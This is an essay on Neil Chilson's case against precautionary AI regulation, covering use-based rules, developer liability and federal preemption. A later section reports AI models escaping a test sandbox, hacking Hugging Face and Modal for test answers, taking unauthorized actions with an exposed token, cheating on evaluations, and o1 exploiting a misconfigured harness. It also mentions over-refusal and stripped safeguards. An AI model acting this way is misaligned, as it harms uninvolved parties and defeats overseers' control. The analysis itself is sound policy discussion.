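# Neil Chilson and the case against precautionary AI regulation

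## Neil Chilson's career and the idea of emergent order

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that argues for fewer barriers to new technology. He opposes precautionary regulation of artificial intelligence, which restricts the technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. He thinks the law should govern uses of AI rather than the models themselves, Congress should override restrictive state AI laws, and developers should not need government approval to release a model. He bases these views on a theory of "emergent order", which grew out of his years at a consumer protection agency and appeared in his 2021 book on leadership, a year before ChatGPT's release.

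### From telecommunications law to AI policy

Chilson studied computer science at Harding University and the University of Illinois and began work as a software developer at Alltel Information Systems, according to *Neil Chilson*, a short biography from the International Center for Law & Economics. He turned to law in the era of music file sharing. As a graduate student he taught a class on computing ethics and got a cease-and-desist letter from a record company, he recalled in *Neil Chilson Helps Turn Knowledge Into Benefits for Humanity*, a podcast interview from Issues in Science and Technology. At George Washington University's law school he learned that Congress made copyright policy, and that a fight over it could take ten years and would probably end in a loss to Disney. He chose telecommunications, where agencies made policy and could finish work on an issue in six months, and practised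 at the firm Wilkinson Barker Knauer.

In January 2014 he joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, where he advised Maureen Ohlhausen, one of its commissioners. Ohlhausen later became acting chairman and appointed him acting chief technologist in July 2017, according to the FTC's *Neil Chilson*. Some later biographies omit the word "acting", including *About Neil*, which Congress posted for a 2025 House hearing, but the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2018) still listed him as acting chief technologist in April 2018. In that job he worked on the economics of privacy, convened a workshop on "informational injury" (the harm people suffer when others expose or misuse data about them) and set up the agency's Blockchain Working Group.

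Chilson went from the FTC to the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together, both part of the industrialist Charles Koch's philanthropic network, where he steered grants and research on technology policy. By 2023, when he gave the Senate Rules Committee a witness biography, he was a senior research fellow at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity. By November 2024, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Neil Chilson* (2024) listed him at the Abundance Institute.

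Chris Koopman, a former executive director of the same Utah State center, founded the institute and runs it. In comments to the federal government that Chilson co-wrote, the Abundance Institute (2025) described its purpose as "creating the cultural and policy environment necessary for emerging technologies" to grow. It had a team of 12 when the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* profiled it. The university announced the partnership in March 2025, and it was to start with AI and energy. There is little public information about the institute's funding. Civic Intelligence, a website that compiles nonprofits' filings, lists only one filing, for 2024, with revenue of about $7.1 million and assets of about $1.5 million. The institute's donation page asks for tax-deductible gifts. The filing entry names no donors, and US law does not require public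 charities to publish them.

Chilson's job at the FTC shaped his argument more than any of the others did. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices without listing them. Deception is illegal only if it is material, meaning that it matters to consumers' decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency can write rules for whole industries, but it mostly brings cases against individual companies over specific practices, and other companies infer from the outcomes what they may do. Ohlhausen defended this method as the right one for fast-moving technology in her October 2015 article *The Procrustean Problem of Prescriptive Regulation*. She thanked Chilson for "important contributions" to the article, and several of its sources and examples reappear in his book.

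### The argument of *Getting Out of Control*

Chilson's *Getting Out of Control* came out on September 23, 2021. It is mostly about leadership, for managers and parents as much as for officials, and includes two policy case studies, on privacy and content moderation. Chilson told the Institute for Humane Studies, which ran a workshop on the manuscript, that he wrote the book because he had repeatedly seen people respond to complex problems by looking for somebody to put in charge. He said his time at the FTC had taught him that regulators and legislators have much less control than that response assumes.

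Chilson defines emergent order as "order with no single individual or entity in control" and finds it in ant colonies, brains, cities and economies. In each, many separate parts follow fairly simple rules and react to their neighbours, producing a pattern that none of them planned. An ant is a simple animal, but a colony behaves in complicated ways that nobody could work out by studying a couple of ants. His most everyday example is the wave at a sports stadium, which a few people start and everyone can see, but no one can steer.

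Economies are the example of emergent order that matters most to Chilson's political argument. In the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *More Than the Sum of the Parts*, a 2026 podcast interview about the book, Chilson used the old free-market essay "I, Pencil", whose point is that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Millions of people contribute the graphite, paint, wood and shipping. If aluminium becomes scarce, its price rises, and pencil makers and car makers each decide how much of it they still want. They don't need to know why the price rose. The metal goes where people value it more, and its use adjusts again when prices change.

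A planner doing the same job would have to collect what all those people know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that this is impossible, and Chilson adopts his argument. Chilson describes "spontaneous order" as Hayek's term for the economic version of emergent order, and names evolutionary biology as the idea's other root. Ohlhausen's article breaks Hayek's "knowledge problem" into parts. The relevant facts are scattered across an industry in fragments that often contradict one another, so gathering them is slow. Some knowledge cannot be gathered because the people who have it cannot put it into words. And what the regulator does collect goes out of date as the industry changes.

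The point about unspoken knowledge comes from James C. Scott, a political scientist whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is a history of grand government schemes that failed. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for skill that people acquire only by practice, such as riding a bicycle. He also supplied the idea of "legibility", that a state must simplify a society into something officials can read before it can act on it. Such simplification keeps what suits the purpose of whoever imposes it and discards the rest. One of Chilson's favourite examples is a road between two towns. People in each town name it after the other one, which tells them where it goes. A mapmaker needs one name for the whole road, so he gives it a number, which suits the map but tells the locals less.

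Chilson had first applied Scott's ideas to technology in a 2021 law journal article, *Seeing (Platforms) Like a State*. Several of the book's policy ideas come from that article, as he noted in his launch notice, *'Getting Out of Control' available September 23*. Talking to Burrus and Powell, who host a libertarian podcast, he turned Scott's conditions for disaster into four pieces of advice for governments and internet platforms. They should avoid oversimplifying, make changes gradually, limit the central authority's power to impose its categories, and give the people inside the system ways to push back.

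Data has become much cheaper to collect since 1945, which might seem to weaken this argument. Ohlhausen replies that officials can now see far more and still miss the practical knowledge, so a decision may look well founded and be wrong. This is a fair point, but it shows only that data leaves a gap, and the size of that gap must vary by industry.

Chilson argues that a leader who lacks control still has influence. In his example of a staff meeting, a manager can set the time and even make attendance compulsory, but cannot make people pay attention. The manager can watch who turns up, ask whether the meeting is useful to them, and change it. Leaders also influence others by example and by improving what he calls the "habits" of an institution, especially the feedback that helps people see when it has gone wrong. He told Issues in Science and Technology that officials who believe they have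 control do worse than officials who know they do not, because the belief itself can magnify the unintended consequences.

The book ends in six principles:

1. Expect complicated results, even from simple actions.
2. Don't try to control what you cannot.
3. Be humble.
4. Push decisions down, close to the important information.
5. Make yourself better, which also influences the people around you.
6. Learn from constraints, and choose them well.

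Chilson added the last two because he sees a temptation in his theory to conclude that nobody needs to do anything, since nobody is in control. "Constraints" here include institutions and social norms. He does not think people flourish by escaping them, and he has said he wants to correct the idea that libertarians and classical liberals see no value in institutions.

### Two defaults for new technology

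The precautionary principle holds that possible serious harm from a new product justifies restricting it before anyone has proved the harm. The classic text is a 1998 statement from a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, which called for protective measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Mild versions of the principle allow a regulator to act under uncertainty, while strict ones require the innovator to prove safety first. Opponents usually have the strict versions in mind.

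Permissionless innovation, the opposite default to precaution, lets people try new products without asking, and society deals with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst in the same free-market circles, did much to spread the term with his book *Permissionless Innovation*. He applied it to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), arguing that precaution stops people from learning by trial and error and that its main drawback, the inventions nobody makes, goes unseen.

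Each default favours a different kind of rule. Ex ante rules, such as licences and compulsory tests, apply before any harm occurs. Ex post rules, such as damages and fines, penalise or compensate for harm afterwards. The FTC's Section 5 cases are mostly ex post.

Emergent order supports the second default, enforcement after the fact, because of what officials can know in advance. An official writing a rule for an entire industry has to know how people will use the product, what will go wrong and how often, and what compliance will cost. Much of that knowledge doesn't exist until people use the product. An enforcer acting afterwards needs the facts of one case and a general principle to judge them by, and a mistake mainly affects one company.

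Chilson argues that a detailed statute may be clear when it passes and still need constant revision, because it describes one state of the technology. US communications law, for example, sorts services into categories that made sense when telephone and cable were different businesses, and lawyers now fight over which category suits their clients. By contrast, the basic principles of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, rarely need changing. He grants that although a court can settle one dispute quickly, "you don't get an overall solution".

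Chilson uses medical privacy as an example of a hidden downside. He says that much of the world's genetic research draws on databases from South Korea and the United Kingdom, and that a representative American one could help solve many kinds of health problems. The US health privacy rules, HIPAA, make such a database hard to assemble. He objects that the people who wrote the rules never consciously chose privacy over the database, and could hardly have done so because they could not have imagined it, though he does not call the rules a mistake.

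Chilson's arguments leave room for some regulation, but he prefers rules that follow experience. He has praised a Utah scheme that lets a company negotiate terms with the state's Department of Commerce if it is unsure how existing rules apply to its AI product. The first company to do so, which made an app to support teenagers' mental health, got guidance and some protection from surprise penalties. The department used what it had learned to propose a bill on mental health apps, and the legislature passed a version of it.

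One weakness in the argument is that if nobody can foresee what a rule will do to a complex system, nobody can foresee what a powerful new product will do to it either. The first of the six principles applies to both. The case for going ahead therefore also depends on assuming that a bad product does limited damage, which people will notice and can repair, while a bad rule lingers. That is plausible for most software, and Thierer is open about where it stops being so. He would reserve the most extreme precautions for harms that are, for instance, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he included autonomous weapons in that category. He thought the vast majority of AI technologies fell outside it, but he was writing in May 2022, about the systems of that time.

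### When emergent order does harm

The definition of emergent order does not require the result to be good. Army ants that lose the trail can follow one another in a circle until they die, each obeying the same rule that normally feeds the colony. In a bank run, each depositor acts sensibly by withdrawing money before the others do, but together they ruin a bank that might have survived. Storr (2008), writing in a tradition close to Chilson's, described mob behaviour and negative belief systems as "perverse emergent orders", which arise in the same way as language or the common law but benefit nobody. The Bactra Review's *The Self-Organizing Economy* quotes a passage in which the economist Paul Krugman accused popular writers on complexity of presuming that self-organization is good.

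Chilson acknowledges that emergent order has produced terrible things, and his book lists widespread racism among them. When Christopher Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance raised this with him, he answered that emergent order "does not work if individuals do not act", and pointed to Rosa Parks, whose refusal to give up a bus seat set off the Montgomery boycott. Mitchell thought the book had the Parks story wrong, since she was a trained activist following a strategy. Chilson replied that he had certainly oversimplified the story in the book and had perhaps drawn the wrong lesson from it. His answer is a reasonable account of how change starts, but it explains less well how segregation ended, because that also took the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a general federal prohibition that bound restaurants and larger employers across the country in advance.

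Chilson has a better answer on pollution. A factory that pollutes a river does not bear the cost, so it has too little incentive to stop, and there is a case for the state to intervene. The state should then put the cost on the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent the damage most cheaply, which is often but not always the factory. This gives him a test for intervention that does not depend on whether a technology is new or frightening. The test works best where someone can measure the harm and trace it to a source. It works badly for bank runs, because no depositor has done anything wrong and there is nobody to sue afterwards. The United States has dealt with runs since the 1930s by insuring deposits, which works because the insurance is in place before a panic starts.

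Mitchell also raised private concentrations of power, such as the data that Google and Meta hold about nearly everyone. Chilson replied by asking, as the FTC does, what the harm is. He said that size and information deserve attention, but that a regulator who cannot identify the harm cannot choose a remedy. He worries most about government agencies buying such data without a warrant.

The economist James Buchanan extended the objection to the rules under which people interact. The Daily Economy's *What Can and Cannot Be Planned* explains that Buchanan, unlike Hayek, saw no reason to expect good rules to emerge on their own. He thought people are bad at telling which of the surviving rules are good, and that in some important cases they have to design rules themselves. Chilson's position allows for this. He told Mitchell that neither design nor emergence is always better, that his book is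 a corrective to a human habit of turning to design too early, and that interventions in markets are risky "even if you must do them" occasionally. So to oppose a proposed AI law, Chilson has to show that it would do more harm than waiting, not merely that somebody designed it.

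## Why Chilson would regulate uses of AI and not models

Chilson objects to laws about AI models mainly because they apply at the point where officials know least. A model is the trained program, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The developer is the company that builds it, and the deployer is whoever puts it to a particular use, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it. One company can be both. Chilson would regulate the uses and hold deployers responsible for them.

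### From an undefined term to a rule about uses

Chilson's argument starts from the difficulty of defining AI. A 2023 Senate bill would have required a disclaimer on political ads containing images or video made wholly or partly by generative AI. In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration* (2023), Chilson described an imaginary advertising manager whose team made an ordinary ad. Their camera used algorithms to keep faces in focus, their editing software replaced power lines with blue sky, and another program made the actors appear to speak Hindi. He concluded that the disclaimer could end up on every political ad and would not help voters judge which ones were true. The FTC's rule against deceptive advertising avoids this problem because it applies regardless of the tools used to make an ad.

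This is a good objection to laws whose scope depends on the word "AI". Arbel, Tokson and Lin's *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the US Code's definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That would include a route planner. But a legislature can regulate frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, without relying on that word. California's 2025 law on such models identifies them by the amount of computation used to train them.

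The second step is that a model is a general-purpose tool. In 2024 a federal agency asked whether the law should treat models differently if their developers publish the weights, the numbers from training that make a model work. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment*, answered that every harm on the agency's list would come from somebody using a model. They argued that nobody could list all the uses in advance, so regulators should work where they can observe harms and remedies. Existing laws also cover many uses. For example, a lender that discriminates by race breaks the law whether or not it uses a model.

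Chilson and Whitehair compared models to electricity. Electricians need licences, appliances must meet standards, and a householder can sue over faulty wiring. The rules for power stations cover the dangers and economics of generating power, not the prevention of house fires. By the same logic, they wrote, regulation of models "should focus on any direct risks of developing models" and leave out the risks of use. They expected the direct risks to be small, since building a model is physically much safer than generating electricity.

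The comparison with electricity leaves out that a developer has far more say than a power company in how people can use its product, even if the developer cannot foresee each use. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, but developers train their models to behave in certain ways and to refuse some requests.

A year later, in *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith (2025) asked the White House to adopt the use-based approach as federal policy. They wrote that AI models "pose no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes".

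### Who should pay for the harm

Chilson and Smith predict three bad effects if developers become broadly liable for what other people do with their models. Developers cannot foresee every use, so they will restrict their models too much. They will also narrow the topics and viewpoints that models will discuss, which Chilson and Smith call self-censorship. The cost of litigation will fall hardest on small and open-source developers, leaving the market to large firms. The programmer Jeremy Howard had made much the same argument, comparing models to web browsers and calculators, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted.

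Some evidence supports the first prediction. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a set of test questions on which models sometimes refused plainly safe requests because the requests mentioned a sensitive subject. Excessive caution is a real problem. But developers were training models to be this cautious before any legislature had made them broadly liable for their users' conduct, so fear of lawsuits is at most part of the cause.

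American history also gives Chilson some support. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* that the United States eliminated or severely limited the tort liability of railways, telecommunications networks, electricity suppliers and internet companies for other people's misuse of their services. Those companies still had duties under particular statutes.

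Chilson and Smith think AI regulation should follow the example of New York's law on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. Suppose a student uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and posts it. The law applies to the student, not to the company that built the generator, and a court can apply it without knowing how the generator works. The student chose the victim and had no legitimate purpose, while the company supplied a tool that other people use for things like book covers.

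The example is well chosen because both the harm and the culprit are clear. It works less well when the poster is anonymous, and punishing him does not take the picture down. Legislatures have therefore added other duties. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove such images on notice, and a California law that requires developers of generative models to provide for digital watermarks. Although the watermark rule applies to developers, it can help enforcers trace a fake. A law that targets a use can also be broad. Federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their breadth could deter parody and satire.

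For AI in general, Chilson and Smith propose three laws:

- A "negative liability" law would limit developers' liability for damage that third parties do with general-purpose models.
- A safe harbor would exempt developers from other state and federal regulatory requirements if they followed a set of light-touch practices. The proposal does not say what the practices would be, and its effect would depend almost entirely on them.
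- A right to compute would protect the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources. Any government restriction would have to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, which is close to the strictest test that American courts apply to limits on speech.

They cited a Montana bill on the right to compute, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025. It is an ordinary state law, so it does not bind Congress, and a later legislature can repeal it. The bill also dealt with AI-controlled critical infrastructure, so its sponsors thought at least one use needed special rules.

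Chilson would leave much of the remaining work to the kind of enforcement he knew at the FTC. He wrote *The Post-Chevron Case for More Case-by-Case* (2024) in response to the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, which ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In it, he argues that Congress should let agencies develop policy through individual cases instead of broad rules.

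These proposals are in some tension. Chilson opposes most advance rules for developers because he thinks the law can deal with harm afterwards, but a negative liability law would weaken the law's ability to do so. He could reply that deployers would still be liable, and so would put market pressure on developers to make models safer. That is plausible for a bank buying a model under contract, but much less so for a criminal who downloads one for free.

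Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difficulty. Researchers spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, although instructions are not the hardest part of making such a weapon. Anyone who used such advice to start an epidemic would plainly be at fault, but might be impossible to find and could never pay for the damage. Only the developer can decide whether to publish the model's weights, and it cannot take them back afterwards. Chilson's own test for pollution puts the cost on whoever can prevent the damage most cheaply, and in AI that would sometimes be the developer.

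Several lawyers therefore want to keep developers liable. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence law for companies that develop and release these models, since they face few rules in advance. Negligence law requires developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, which is much less demanding than predicting every use. Gabriel Weil, a law professor interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, thinks liability may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. Keeping developers liable seems to fit Chilson's preference for courts and general principles better than a special exemption does.

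### The extinction argument

If an AI system could pursue its own goals, it would be hard to argue that all the risk comes from its users. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent system would pursue its own goals and kill everyone. They want governments to stop the research, if necessary by bombing data centres. Chilson reviewed the book in the February/March 2026 issue of the libertarian magazine Reason, under the title *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. He called the proposal "astoundingly casual authoritarianism", but most of the review is about the argument behind it.

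He first rejects the book's definition of intelligence, which combines predicting the world with steering it. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps predicts a journey without driving the car. In his view, the definition assumes that any sufficiently intelligent system will act on the world, which the book needs to prove. Language models only predict the next item in a sequence. When companies turn them into agents, he wrote, the parts that set goals, plan and carry out the plan use traditional techniques that people designed and can interpret.

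The reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that good prediction sometimes requires steering, because some things can be learned only by experiment. Chilson answers that a weather model that could run experiments still could not control the weather. He is right that prediction alone does not produce a goal, but the book has better evidence in its story of a hacking test given to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The blogger cipher recounts the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*. By OpenAI's account, the server that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the system running the test, started the server itself and had it print the answer.

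Nobody designed that plan. Developers now train models by rewarding them for completing long tasks, so the model itself learns to plan, and the ordinary software around it mostly passes its commands to other programs. Chilson's description of agents was therefore wrong on the point that matters most here, though this does not show that the models want to destroy anyone.

Chilson also argues that people can control what they do not fully understand. The book stresses that developers "grow" models through training instead of designing them. He replies that farmers grew food for thousands of years without biochemistry, and that markets, which both predict and steer, have brought prosperity without anybody controlling them. Defenders of the book can reasonably answer that markets consist of people and serve what people will pay for. They can add that farmers could survive a failed crop and try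 again, while the book claims that humanity would not get a second try with a superintelligence.

His third objection, which draws most directly on emergent order, is that some complex systems are impossible to predict efficiently, however clever the observer. A superintelligence would also have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to whatever it does. This is a strong argument against the possibility of an AI that foresees everything, but Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on such an AI. The AI would only have to plan better than its opponents, who face the same uncertainty. People, for example, have driven many species to extinction without being able to predict how ecosystems behave.

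Chilson has a stronger case when he says that the book claims too much. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, whose reviewer agrees with about half of the book, found that it proves "a fair bit less than what it states" and barely argues for two premises it depends on. But the case for regulating models requires only the belief that a model may do damage nobody asked for, which people can hold without believing that extinction is nearly certain.

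### Risk before release

Arbel, Tokson and Lin make the legal case for regulating AI as a technology, from research and development onwards. Models learn abilities that nobody programmed, some of which surprise their developers. They are also opaque, easy to copy and increasingly able to act on their own. Developers have no reliable way to make models act in line with human values while pursuing a goal, which is known as the alignment problem. Arbel, Tokson and Lin accept that AI may bring enormous benefits. But both the benefits and the harms are uncertain, and some of the possible harms are catastrophic, so they favour precaution, with oversight in advance as well as lawsuits afterwards.

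They think developers know too little to go ahead without rules, while Chilson thinks officials know too little to write good ones for models. Their argument is stronger where a harm would be large and hard to undo, and his is stronger where it would be limited and easy to trace. It also matters how long AI will remain comparable to ordinary products. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, grants that treating AI as a product, with liability and enforcement after the fact, is the easiest approach for now, but expects it to stop working soon.

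A third approach, which reflects some of Chilson's doubts, is to regulate large AI developers as companies, as American law does with insurers and financial firms. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for this approach because rules on models and rules on uses may both miss the most worrying risks of frontier development. A company-level rule could cover what a developer does with a model before anyone outside the company has seen it, and would not apply to a small firm that builds an app.

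### When the developer is also the user

In July 2026 two OpenAI models did serious damage during a test that involved no customers. Scientific American reported that OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the models' usual safeguards to see their full abilities. Chan reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company* that the models broke out of the test environment and gained wider access inside OpenAI's systems. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

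An OpenAI agent also got into a customer's material at a second company, Modal, during similar testing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two earlier incidents, one in May involving the software distribution service RubyGems and the other a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Axios also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time.

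Chilson's main statements of the use-based rule predate these incidents, so how the rule applies to them has to be inferred from his wording. His claim still holds in the sense that a model does nothing until somebody runs it, but training and testing are also ways of running it. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Hugging Face case, so a rule that makes deployers responsible would make it responsible. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argue for such a rule, under which the law would treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Chilson's negative liability law would not protect OpenAI here either, because it covers only damage by third parties.

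The result is less clear when an outsider runs the test. The AI Security Institute told agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a simulated network. OpenAI says the model also took two unauthorized actions outside the simulation, one of them using a login token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. The institute had not told the agents how they could use the open internet, and it acknowledged that this may have been a cause. Under Chilson's rule, the institute, as the user, would be the first to answer for any damage, and the negative liability law might shield OpenAI. Yet the model had the same tendency to go beyond its task in both cases, and OpenAI was better placed to correct that through training.

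Existing law may also fit this case badly. The main federal computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this break-in. Scientific American quoted the view that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had done what it was asked, by cheating. Even so, OpenAI asked for a test result, and the model selected the target. Hugging Face could more easily argue that OpenAI had been negligent in isolating the test. A negligence suit would be enforcement after the fact, as Chilson prefers, but the court would be judging how a developer handles an unreleased model.

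Chilson's 2024 comment with Whitehair would allow rules here too, since a break-in during testing is a direct risk of developing a model. But they expected such risks to be small enough to justify lighter regulation than power stations get, and that expectation no longer holds. The known damage at Hugging Face was limited. Axios reports that the only customer assets the models accessed there were solutions to the test, in five datasets. But nothing in the test's design kept the damage that small, because OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet altogether.

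Enforcement after harm occurs also depends on someone discovering what happened. OpenAI identified its models as the attackers on July 21, ten days after the attack. *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, asked whether OpenAI had noticed the intrusion itself or heard about it from Hugging Face. LawAI says that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the EU's AI regulator, perhaps partly because the scope of the legal duty is unclear. A duty to report such incidents would be an advance rule for developers, but it would impose little burden and make Chilson's case-by-case method work better.

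Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to go further. After the Hugging Face attack, they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a 15-page bill aimed at models that escape their guardrails or have inadequate ones, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. A requirement that developers be able to stop a model that escapes during testing could be consistent with Chilson's 2024 position, but one based on what customers might later do with the model would not be.

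## Why Chilson wants Congress to override state AI laws

Most American legislation on AI comes from the states. They enacted 99 AI-related laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by MultiState, a company that tracks bills for its clients. Chilson wants Congress to preempt the restrictive ones, which means overriding them with federal law. The Constitution gives Congress this power, so the dispute is over whether to use it.

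### How one state's rule reaches everyone

Chilson's main argument is that one state's AI law can affect people in every other state. A company that offers a chatbot or hiring tool nationwide usually builds one product. If California requires a change, making it for everyone may be cheaper than maintaining a separate California version. People in the other 49 states then live with a rule that none of their representatives voted for.

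Defenders of state regulation often call the states laboratories of democracy. Chilson extends the metaphor to the fume hood, the ventilated cabinet that contains a laboratory's dangerous vapours. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he says in Nicastro's *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*. His example of escaping fumes is the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, which he says force national companies to re-engineer their products.

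Lawyers make a similar argument from the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits state laws that burden interstate trade, even where Congress has not acted. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) argues that no state may project its laws into another, even as an experiment. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states. Even *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm with a stake in lighter regulation, accepts that states can set standards for people and businesses within their borders. Courts will therefore probably leave many state AI laws standing, so Chilson needs Congress to override them.

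He also argues that differing state laws, which critics call a patchwork, protect large companies. A company has to find out which laws cover it, keep the records each one requires and sometimes build different versions of a product. Much of this work costs a ten-person firm as much as it costs a large one. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his testimony to a House antitrust subcommittee on April 2, 2025, Chilson warned of "high compliance costs that only the largest players can afford". He cited the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often use political influence to shape regulation so that it keeps competitors out.

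The AI companies' own lobbying only partly fits Stigler's theory. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* suggests that lawmakers should ask why Anthropic, a leading developer, is calling for regulation. But OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited money) that is trying to get state AI laws preempted, as Stan reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on such laws as "far too blunt an instrument", according to Weinberg in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. Large firms may well prefer a single national rule because they then have only one legislature to persuade, so if Stigler is right, a weak federal law deserves as much suspicion as a strict state one.

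### The figures in the House testimony

Chilson's testimony was mostly about how much competition there already was in AI. He said 11 developers had produced models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, and venture capitalists had put $131.5 billion into AI startups that year. The largest cloud provider had about 30% of its market, down from 33%. He also said investors had funded 1,812 new AI startups "last year", but he was citing a report published in 2024, so the figure is probably for 2023. He argued that overregulation threatened this competition, and pointed to more than 900 AI bills that state legislators had introduced since January.

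By 2026 the count of 11 developers is little evidence of frontier competition, because matching a 2023 model no longer shows that a company can compete at the frontier. The investment and cloud figures describe the 2024 market. The number of bills has kept growing. Legislators had introduced 1,208 by the end of 2025, and Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reported in June that more than 1,500 were under consideration.

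Even in 2025, these figures supported only the claim that competition was strong. To argue that state laws would harm it, Chilson relied on Stigler and on general reasoning about compliance costs. He did not measure what any state AI law had cost. Investment boomed in a year when the states enacted 99 AI laws, but that doesn't refute him, because very few of those laws put duties on companies and the broadest had not taken effect.

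### From the March 2025 proposals to federal action

Three weeks before the hearing, Chilson and Smith had sent the White House a plan for dealing with the states. The table compares the plan's main proposals with later federal action, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of that action.

| Proposal, March 2025 | Federal action by early December 2026 |
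|---|---|
| An executive order declaring a single, light-touch national regime for AI | President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025 |
| Guidance on when a state's AI laws would cost it federal money, including CHIPS Act funds for semiconductors and BEAD funds for broadband | The order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD money |
| A Justice Department strategy to support private lawsuits under the dormant Commerce Clause | The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws itself |
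| Comments from the FTC to state legislatures on how AI bills would affect competition | In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides acts like Colorado's where the two conflict |
| A federal law preempting restrictive state rules | The White House published a framework for such a law on March 20, 2026, but Congress has not passed one |

Chilson and Smith also wanted faster federal permits for projects in AI-friendly states, and they wanted federal contractors to be exempt from state AI rules that would interfere with their contracts.

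The resemblance is close, but it does not show that the White House took the ideas from Chilson and Smith. Washington has long pressured states by attaching conditions to federal money, and a month earlier a16z had published its own paper on the roles of Congress and the states, which Chilson and Smith cited. Their comment also allowed the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so the lack of credit is not evidence either way. The administration went further than they had asked. It went to court itself instead of backing private plaintiffs, and the FTC claimed that some state laws were already invalid. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

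Congress has been much harder to persuade. The 2025 budget bill at one point included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and tied it to new federal broadband (BEAD) money, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The institute points out that the measure would have eliminated nearly all state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". Trump then asked Republicans to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. That also failed, after several Republicans, including Representatives Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, objected to it as federal overreach.

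Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried a narrower approach. Their draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026), specifically laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from putting new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users and protect minors.

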